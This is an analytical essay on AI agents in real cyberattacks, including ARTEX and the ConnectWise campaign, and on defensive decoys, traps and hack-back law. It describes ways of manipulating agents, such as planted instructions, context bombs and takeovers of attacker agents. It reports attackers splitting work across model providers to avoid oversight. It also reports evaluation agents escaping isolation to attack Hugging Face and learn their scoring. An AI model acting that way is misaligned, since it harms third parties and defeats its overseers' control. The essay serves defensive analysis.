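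In September 2025, Anthropic detected that a group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations at once, including technology companies, financial firms and government bodies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work.

That percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, not how many of the 30 attacks succeeded. A person who does a tenth of the work may still choose the targets and decide what to steal. Those decisions are also good opportunities to notice that something is fake, so a campaign that is 90% automated could be considerably harder to deceive than the fully automated agents in most experiments.

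Anthropic could see what the attackers were asking its model to do, but their victims could not. Attackers can easily limit what a provider sees. In February 2026, researchers discovered a compromise of Mexican government and water utilities in which the attackers had combined Claude with OpenAI's models, so neither company could see all of the work. If attackers run an open model on their own computers, no provider can see any of their work.

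Attackers also need to trust what their agents report. Mittelsteadt and colleagues regard hallucination, in which a model states invented things as fact, as a weakness that is fading quickly. As evidence, they note that AI-written reports of imaginary flaws flooded the programmes that pay people to find bugs in 2025, but by 2026 the software project Curl was getting more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI. Decoys may still fool agents that hallucinate less, because the false file or password really is there for them to read.

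By September 2026, Google had found a campaign in which agents did nearly everything. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attackers' agents broke into a cloud resource, then prepared and ran a campaign that stole credentials in bulk, all in less than six hours. The headline comes from John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, who said that all attackers can be assumed to use AI "in some capacity". That would include a criminal who uses a chatbot to translate an email, so it doesn't show how many attackers use agents. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that the same September research found only the more advanced attackers beginning to move from simple prompting to agents.

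### ARTEX

ARTEX made that move much easier. It works with any AI model and can carry out an attack from reconnaissance to data theft with little human help. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it free on GitHub in July 2026. Roh and colleagues, citing Google and Microsoft, write that criminals and spies were using it by late August. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice that also dates the first campaigns to August at the latest. The notice lists victims in ten sectors, from semiconductors to law.

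On 8 October, after attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, the developer of ARTEX announced that there would be no more public releases. The developer said that ARTEX was meant for authorised testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

By then it was too late to recall the code. In late November, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) reported conversations with several people who were still offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it. *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that a criminal group called Storm-3358 started using ARTEX against financial organisations in October, the month of the withdrawal.

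Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public when the security company checked. Censys found slightly fewer at about the same time. Both figures count installations, and a single installation might be used to attack hundreds of organisations or might belong to a student who tried the tool once.

On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used ARTEX to speed up their existing work. In a news story from the same day, *Microsoft*, Greig (2026) says the six groups include state-backed ones from China and North Korea. One is Salt Typhoon, which US agencies blame for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Greig also cites press reports that attackers allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies.

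The many attackers who use ARTEX share its weaknesses. A decoy that fools the tool with its default settings could work against both a bank robber and a spy agency, and Roh and colleagues' laboratory results suggest that such decoys exist. The tool's withdrawal may prolong these weaknesses, because no official update will now fix the original version and users depend on whoever maintains their copy. But the groups with the most money and skill are also the most likely to modify their copies.

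### The ConnectWise attack

One of the best-documented uses of ARTEX is an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. Its Cloud Backup service protects data that customers keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so those customers' systems already trust it. Greig reported in October that attackers stole the service's credentials and used them to get into systems where customers had installed it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which attackers break into one supplier to reach many of its customers.

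Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government that has been stealing data since 2021. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) quotes Microsoft's finding that the group reached more than 2,250 tenants (organisations' accounts in Microsoft's cloud), making 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute.

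Microsoft says that most of the group's targeting failed, but that Storm-0940 gained lasting, privileged access at "many" organisations. In several cases, according to Microsoft, it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

Account lockout, an old defence, seems to have stopped much of the password guessing. Nearly 98% of all the responses came from accounts that were locked after too many attempts. Microsoft recorded more than 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October alone. At 2,900 attempts per minute, that many would take only about 38 minutes, so the attack probably reached that speed only in a burst.

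It was also too fast for a language model to have considered each attempt, since 2,900 per minute is about 48 per second. More likely, an agent or its operator started a script. Another security company, Huntress, examined the same attack in *AI, Scripts, Operator*. It found that its own data fitted "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", which it considers consistent with Microsoft's conclusion that an AI agent drove the attack. But a skilled person with good scripts and no AI might leave similar traces, so Huntress' data only weakly support that conclusion.

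Other evidence suggests that agents can work more independently. Check Point studied ARTEX from inside attackers' control consoles and found that operators could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports a similar finding from Google. Both kinds of evidence can be right, because a spy agency may supervise its agents closely while a criminal with thousands of targets does not.

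Which decoys can work depends partly on how much of the attack the model carries out. A password-guessing script will set off the alarm on a fake account, but only a model or a person can be misled by a fake security report or a maze of invented folders.

Whether an attacker encounters a decoy also depends on its route. In most experiments, an agent explores an unfamiliar application and comes across decoys as it goes. Storm-0940 entered the systems of ConnectWise's customers through an application they already trusted, so it would not have come across a fake login page on a customer's website. It might have found a canary credential stored with the backup service's real ones. Greig's November article also says that attackers have used ARTEX to search public code repositories for exposed secrets, which is also likely to turn up canary credentials. An alarm from a public repository wouldn't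 reveal much about the visitor, though, because ordinary scripts search there for keys as well.

ConnectWise shut down several services about a week after the failed sign-ins of 11 October, so human defenders had time to respond to the campaign as a whole. Greig's October article is therefore too pessimistic about the campaign when it describes 2,900 attempts per minute as a pace that leaves them no time. That description is closer to the truth for a customer that lost control of its account in under three hours. Still, three hours would be enough for a security team that got an alarm in the first few minutes. Tracebit's canaries usually raised an alarm that early in its tests.

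### Intruders who use the victim's agent

Attackers have also used their victims' own agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that in the s1ngularity attack of 2025, attackers hijacked their targets' AI agents to manage the theft of data. Such an agent is useful to an attacker because it may already have permission to read the user's files, and its activity may look normal to security software.

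This differs from prompt injection if the intruder can already run commands on the victim's machine, because the intruder can then start the agent and give it a request as its owner would. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data might obey, because the request comes through the channel the owner normally uses. Limiting what the agent can read would help more, as would a model that refuses to collect secrets for anyone.

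A canary credential could still work here, because a hijacked agent that gathers every key it can find will gather the false one too.

Attackers have therefore turned the other side's agents to their own use in one real case, whereas NebuSec and Joensen took over ARTEX in tests. This is some evidence that attackers have an advantage, but one case doesn't show how often such takeovers happen. Defenders who take over a criminal's agent also have legal reasons not to disclose it.

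### Who can see an agent at work

Each kind of field evidence comes from somebody with a partial view.

| Observer | What the observer can see | What the observer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot owner | Everything visitors do in the honeypot | Attackers who go elsewhere |
| Victim | Requests and commands on its own systems | The attacker's model, instructions and reasoning |
| Model provider | What attackers ask its own models to do | Work that attackers give to other models |
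| Investigator with access to an attacker's console | The objective and the agents' activity | Attackers who protect their consoles |
| Internet scanner | Exposed installations of a tool | Hidden installations, and the purpose of exposed ones |

A victim usually can't tell which model attacked it. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the attacker's model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent. Unit 42 could do so only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and settings files. Pasquini and colleagues designed traps to identify a model without such a leak, and these have worked in experiments.

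The most detailed evidence therefore comes from attackers who make mistakes. These attackers may also be easier to deceive, since someone who leaves a console open to the internet has probably not prepared their agent for honeypots. Investigators who relied only on these attackers' logs would probably overestimate how often decoys fool attackers' agents in general.

The speed of an attack does not reliably show whether an AI agent was involved. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a Palo Alto Networks finding that the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 extracted data four times as fast as a year earlier, and they treat it as evidence of what AI can do. Better scripts or better-prepared criminals could have produced some of that increase.

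Many of these accounts also come from companies that sell security products and benefit when customers worry about AI. That is a reason for caution about words such as "autonomous", which outsiders can seldom check, but not for dismissing the accounts. The FBI's notice supports their basic point that attackers are using ARTEX against many organisations.

### Have decoys caught agents in real intrusions?

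Reworr and Volkov's honeypot, a decoy deployed outside the laboratory, exposed a fast visitor that was probably an agent. But the honeypot protected nothing, and the visitor had not broken into any real system. Grafana Labs' canary credential exposed a real intruder, but this is evidence about agents only if an agent carried out the intrusion. Confirming the laboratory results would require a case with a real victim and an attacker known to be an agent.

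Greig's account of the ConnectWise attack mentions no decoys. This omission means little, because most organisations prefer not to advertise their use of deception, especially when a decoy has just worked. Intrusions that end within minutes also rarely make the news. But companies that sell decoys have a strong motive to publicise successes, so a continued lack of public cases would gradually become more informative.

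To show that a decoy exposed an agent, a defender would need a record of the decoy's alarm, preferably raised before any other warning, and separate evidence that the visitor was an agent. That evidence could come from a model provider's records, the attacker's console or a trap designed to identify models.

It is harder to show that a decoy stopped an agent. An agent that ceases activity after touching a decoy may have given up, but the defenders may also have cut it off, or its operator may have moved on to an easier victim. Logs from the attacker's side could settle this by showing whether the agent believed the decoy and what it did next. Check Point's work suggests that investigators can occasionally get such information.

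Even a well-documented success would not show how much decoys help on average. For that, a security company could give decoys to a random half of its customers and compare how many in each half suffer a serious breach. Suppose that 2% of customers without decoys suffer one in a year, compared with 1% of those with them (both invented figures). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about

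$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times 0.98+0.01\times 0.99)}{(0.02-0.01)^2}\approx 2{,}300$$

customers in each half. The total of 4,600 is about twice the number of tenants that Storm-0940 reached. If the company chose customers who face frequent attacks, with breach rates of 20% and 10%, about 200 in each half would be enough.

The formula assumes that breaches are independent. Supply-chain attacks break that assumption, since one stolen set of credentials can open hundreds of customers' systems on the same day. A real trial would therefore need more customers, or customers spread across many suppliers. It would also need a way to tell agents from other intruders, or it would measure how well decoys work against all attackers.

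## What the balance encourages developers, attackers and defenders to do

Developers, attackers and defenders can all read the experiments on deception, and some have already changed what they do. There is much better evidence of what they have done than of why, so their motives must mostly be inferred from what each stands to gain or lose.

### Training models to ignore planted orders

A developer that trains its model to ignore instructions in emails, files and web pages protects its customers. The training also protects attackers who use the model, because defenders may plant instructions in files to disrupt an attacker's agent. It would be hard to train the model to ignore malicious instructions but follow defensive ones, since both are written by a stranger to divert an agent from its operator's task.

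Attackers may have benefited already, since blunt injected orders worked less often in the 2026 experiments than in the 2024 ones. Nobody has shown how much of the change came from deliberate training, and the experiments used different text, models and harnesses.

Developers still have good reason to train agents to resist planted instructions. Most of their paying customers are honest and lose money when somebody hijacks their agents. Defenders can also replace the traps that this resistance defeats more easily than customers can make up for a model's lack of resistance. An agent that ignores every planted instruction can still try a fake password. A company whose assistant has to read email has fewer alternatives, because each limit on what the assistant may do makes it less useful. Training for resistance therefore probably helps defenders more than it hurts them.

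A developer could train models to stop whenever a system displays an agreed notice that it is private. But attackers could delete the notice from their own agents' input, and could put it in malware to stop defenders' agents from examining it.

### Guardrails, open weights and versions for security work

Guardrails make a model refuse harmful work even when its operator asks for it. They can prevent an attack from starting, and a context bomb, which is planted text that triggers them, can set them off halfway through one. In examples from Schneier on Security, the text asks for instructions for making inhalable anthrax spores or, for Chinese models, refers to "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989.

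Better resistance to injection could make context bombs ineffective, because a model that treated the anthrax request as ordinary file content would continue the attack. A provider's separate filter might still end the session, but that can also hurt honest customers. For example, a criminal could put the same text in malware so that a defender's agent refuses to analyse it. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to make their filters harder to trigger this way, which would weaken context bombs.

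The conflict is sharper for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker can retrain the model to remove its refusals and try to keep its resistance to injection. The developer cannot suspend the attacker's account or watch the attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warned in May of sophisticated attacks "beyond the reach of any model provider or cloud host". In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a full test intrusion.

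A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it, so a decoy that fools it today should keep fooling it unless the attacker changes the harness.

Some models, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, are meant for security work. A model for professional testers has to carry out steps that an ordinary model might refuse, so its developer must rely more on checking who uses it. A criminal who steals an approved customer's account would get round that check. However, such models are not necessarily hard to deceive, and GPT-5.6 Cyber rarely got past Tracebit's traps.

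### When the developer's own agents attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation scored them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

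The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in seems a clear example of such an action. The clause might also cover a customer's agent that obeys a planted instruction and attacks somebody else, which would give developers another reason to train models to resist such instructions. It less clearly covers a criminal's deliberate attack, because the agent does what its user intends. The clause might therefore do little to discourage developers from releasing models that criminals find useful, unless "unintended" refers to the developer's intentions.

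Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) write in *Cyber Offense* that responsibility for an agent's unauthorised actions could fall on the software's developer, the organisation that deploys the agent and the operator of the network it runs on.

### What would deter an attacker

Tracebit's traps raised the cost of running GPT-6 Astra from about $2 to about $20 per objective. If an attacker expected to earn $10,000 from each objective, such as a database it could sell, the traps would reduce its profit by less than 0.2%, which would hardly deter anyone.

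The same increase could stop somebody who attacks indiscriminately. If one objective in 1,000 is worth $10,000 and the rest are worthless, the average objective brings in $10. The attacker makes an average of $8 per objective when each costs $2, and loses $10 when each costs $20. Traps that raise attackers' costs should therefore push them towards richer targets.

Detection can cost the attacker far more. Let $q$ be the chance that the defender removes the attacker before it reaches the objective, $V$ the objective's value, $c$ the model cost and $L$ whatever else the attacker loses if the defender catches it. The expected profit is

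$$(1-q)V-c-qL.$$

Suppose a successful attack is worth $V=\$10{,}000$, each attempt costs $c=\$20$, and the defender detects half of all attempts. An attacker who loses only the $20 when caught still expects a profit of $4,980 per attempt. Detection halves the defender's expected losses, but the attacker still has a strong incentive to try again. Deterring this attacker would take a detection rate of at least 99.8%.

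The detection rate needed to deter an attack can be much lower if a detected attacker also loses something valuable, such as a secret software flaw that the defender reports and the maker then fixes. If that loss, $L$, is $5,000, attacking becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds about 67%. If $L$ is $20,000, the threshold is 33%. A criminal using a guessed password and a disposable server has very little to lose, so even good detection may not deter them, though it still protects the target.

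Lost time matters less to an attacker who can run more agents at once. It matters more to one who has a single way in, and it also gives the defender longer to respond. In Tracebit's October test, the traps lengthened Astra's average run from 9 minutes to 81. Suppose an intruder can expect an hour on average before somebody discovers it (an invented figure), with the same risk of discovery in every minute. The chance of staying undiscovered falls from

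$$e^{-9/60}\approx 0.86 \qquad\text{to}\qquad e^{-81/60}\approx 0.26.$$

The delay reduces the attacker's expected takings from a $10,000 objective by about $6,000, from about $8,600 to $2,600. By comparison, the extra model fees are $18. If nobody is watching, the attacker loses only 72 minutes.

### Why isolation and cross-checking pay

Isolation requires little of an attacker and keeps the loss of one agent from bringing down a whole campaign. Many attackers still don't use it, perhaps because careless operators have faced few consequences. The known takeovers of ARTEX happened in tests, and a criminal who has never lost a container may not think about protecting it. If police or security companies began taking over real attackers' agents, isolation would probably spread quickly.

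Attackers can also protect themselves from deception by checking information against several sources. *Deception for the Cyber Defender* borrows a military principle called the "Jones Dilemma", which holds that deception gets harder as the target gains more ways to confirm what is real. It adds that attackers often don't think about this because they don't expect defenders to deceive them.

An attacking agent inside a network gets most of its information from the network's owner, but it may also be able to check that information against old internet scans, job adverts that name the company's software, or files from an earlier theft. If a fake has a 50% chance of surviving each independent check, only one in eight survives three. A few dollars of extra model use for these checks is a small cost when the target is worth $10,000.

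The main danger for an attacker is that checking for decoys inside the network may raise an alarm, so it has reason to use outside sources first and leave risky tests, such as logging in with a key it has found, until last. A defender can respond by making the outside sources match the decoy, perhaps with a job advert that mentions the fake system, but that takes more staff time.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how common decoys are. Suppose an attacker who uses a fake key loses access worth $5,000, and a quiet check costs $20 and always exposes a fake. The check is worth making if more than one key in 250 is fake. Widespread use of decoys would therefore make attackers more careful, and the first defenders to use them may benefit because some attackers have not yet learned to check.

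### Whether defenders will make the effort

Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist and self-described fan of deception, has seen interest in it rise and fade several times. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* (2026), he argues that the current interest may fade too. Companies have treated decoys as optional, and he has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require them. In 2018, Forrester analyst Josh Zelonis explained companies' lukewarm response by saying "it's just something else on their network that they have to deal with".

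The market for deception products followed the same pattern. Larger companies bought four of five leading vendors on a 2021 list, and some identity-management and data-protection products now include decoys.

Zeltser accepts that AI strengthens the case for deception. Companies can no longer count on patching every flaw before somebody exploits it, and a decoy can expose an intruder who got in through an unpatched one. Decoys might also catch employees' AI agents exceeding their permissions. But AI also gives security teams other urgent problems, and he thinks whether they use decoys will depend on how much attention they can spare. He suggests adding decoys to projects that already have a team's attention, such as work on identity systems, secrets or AI agents.

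Zeltser's argument is about how many defenders will use deception, not how well it works. He supports it with a history of the market, not current adoption figures, but that history is consistent with defenders being overstretched. In another post, he says deception needs central management and so may be practical only for mature, well-funded organisations. This objection applies less to decoys that come with a product a company already uses, because the vendor has done much of the work.

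Governments are showing more interest in using AI to divert attackers. The US Army wants AI agents that lure attackers away from its most important systems, so that the attackers use up their tokens on less important parts of the network. Attackers backed by a state can easily afford the tokens, so the Army would probably benefit more from diverting them than from making them spend money.

In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued its first guidance on decoys, which describes cheap ways for operators of critical infrastructure to detect and distract intruders (Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*). Organisations struggle to detect intruders who use real passwords and the network's own tools (gHale, 2026, *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies*). A decoy helps because even someone with a valid password has no reason to touch it.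 The guidance is not binding, and an insurance policy that required decoys would probably persuade more companies to install them.

### Whether to publish a trap

Publishing a trap lets other defenders use it and lets attackers study it. Security researchers have often published theirs, as Tracebit, NebuSec, and Pasquini and colleagues did.

Suppose a secret trap would protect one company for 24 months, while a published trap would protect 500 companies for two months before attackers learn to avoid it (these figures are invented). Publishing the trap would provide 1,000 company-months of protection instead of 24. But if most of those companies take three months to install it, publishing helps hardly anyone, and the original user loses 22 months of protection. Whether to publish depends on whether defenders can install the trap faster than attackers adapt to it, and attackers who share a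 popular tool may all be able to adapt through a single update.

Secrecy does not last forever either. A commenter on Schneier's post about context bombs predicted that attackers would notice their agents stopping, look at their logs and add filters. They could do that even if nobody published the trap, and if many attackers meet the same trap, they will have many chances to work it out.

Defenders can freely publish methods that still work when attackers know about them, such as canary credentials, and privately share details of traps that work only if attackers don't know about them. Private sharing would help fewer organisations, and an attacker could infiltrate a large sharing group, but the traps should keep working for longer.

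DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that US companies that share information about threats are protected from liability until 11 December 2026 under a stopgap. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. If the protections lapse, companies may share less.

Security vendors that publish traps may have different interests from the companies that use them. A vendor gains attention and perhaps customers from a clever trap, while the companies that rely on it lose protection when it stops working. The vendor may then sell them a replacement. Publication can still be justified, because other researchers can test a public trap and find its faults.

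### What the law lets defenders do

US law strongly discourages defenders from acting on an attacker's machine. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to intentionally access a "protected computer" without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, code or command and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

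A protected computer can be almost any computer connected to the internet, because the definition covers machines that affect interstate or foreign commerce. The definition can include a machine abroad if its use affects US commerce or communication. The basic offence of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison, or up to five in more serious cases, such as when the information is worth more than $5,000. Intentional damage can carry up to ten years for a first offence if it causes at least $5,000 of losses in a year. People who suffer damage or loss can often sue as well.

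The statute has no exception for victims who strike back, though it exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

Raghavan and colleagues give a rule of thumb that actions within a defender's own network are generally lawful, while actions beyond it carry legal risk. Applied to the traps in the experiments, the rule gives roughly these results:

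| Defender's action | Where it takes effect | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Running a honeypot, tarpit or shadow copy | The defender's network | Generally low |
| Receiving an alert when somebody uses a canary credential | The defender's own account | Generally low |
| Tracking a stolen file from the attacker's machine | The attacker's machine | Uncertain |
| Running code on the attacker's machine, as in Mantis's counterstrike | The attacker's machine | High |
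| Shutting down a server that seems to belong to the attacker | The attacker's machine, or another victim's | High |

Raghavan and colleagues say that a canary file that keeps reporting its location after it is stolen could break the law. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the lawyer John Carlin calls such devices a "grayer area" and says that using one to cause damage looks more like a traditional hack-back.

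It is risky for a defender to argue that an attacking agent's operator let the defender's program in because the agent chose to download and run it. Raghavan and colleagues, discussing fake identities on criminal forums, warn that access obtained by deception could count as unauthorised, and the same reasoning might apply to a program planted as a trap.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets organisations monitor their own networks and use defensive measures there. The Act's text on the Cyber Policy Portal excludes measures that give unauthorised access to other people's systems or substantially harm them. The definition of a defensive measure seems to comfortably cover a fake security report, but not a program that takes over the attacker's container.

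A defender remains responsible for what its AI agent does. Raghavan and colleagues describe an intruder who has taken over a switch inside a company's network. The company's agent may lawfully investigate the switch, but if it follows the intruder onto a third party's computer and acts there, the company could face criminal and civil liability. An attacker might also plant false evidence that leads a defender's agent to attack a hospital. These risks are a strong reason to require human approval before an agent acts outside the company's network.

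### Hacking back with permission

Some people want the law to allow more hacking back. According to the law review article *Delegating Hacking Back*, victims of ransomware (malware that locks data until the victim pays) can do little except pay, report the crime to overburdened agencies or shut down. Members of Congress proposed an Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. On 15 July 2026, Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to let the president issue cyber letters of marque (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026). Governments once used letters of marque to authorise private ships to attack their enemies.

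Schneier (2026), in *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, objects that a defender who hacks back may hit the wrong target, because the machine that seems to be attacking may itself be under somebody else's control. Raghavan and colleagues add that attackers often rent space in the cloud, where an operation against one customer can affect others on the same hardware. Attackers may also retaliate. During a US operation against the Chinese group Flax Typhoon, the attackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic and gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI, a restraint that a private company could not count on.

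The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, in practice created a limited exception to the ban. It directs officials to set up a programme in which vetted US companies, acting on the government's behalf and under its supervision, may spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation in writing, and the departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit for breaking its contract.

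The need to wait for written approval makes the programme poorly suited to stopping an attack in progress. In the ConnectWise campaign, attackers gained privileged access to some customers in less than three hours. The programme could be more useful against servers that criminals use for weeks, including the control panels of tools such as ARTEX. It excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one, so it would not cover every group that uses ARTEX. But it treats a foreign group as independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

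Companies may also hesitate to join. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) notes that the memorandum gives them no immunity. Someone harmed by an operation might still sue, because it is unclear how far the law enforcement exception protects a private company working for the government. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that in mid-October the government was still choosing the programme's leaders, and that payment and protections for companies were unresolved.

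Companies can already use court orders to disrupt attackers' servers, which is safer than breaking into other people's machines. In 2020, Microsoft obtained an emergency court order and disabled the internet addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, a network of infected computers. Google has since used court-authorised action to take down dozens of web domains belonging to IPIDEA, a network that routes traffic through other people's home connections. A court order takes preparation, so it cannot stop an agent that is already inside a network.
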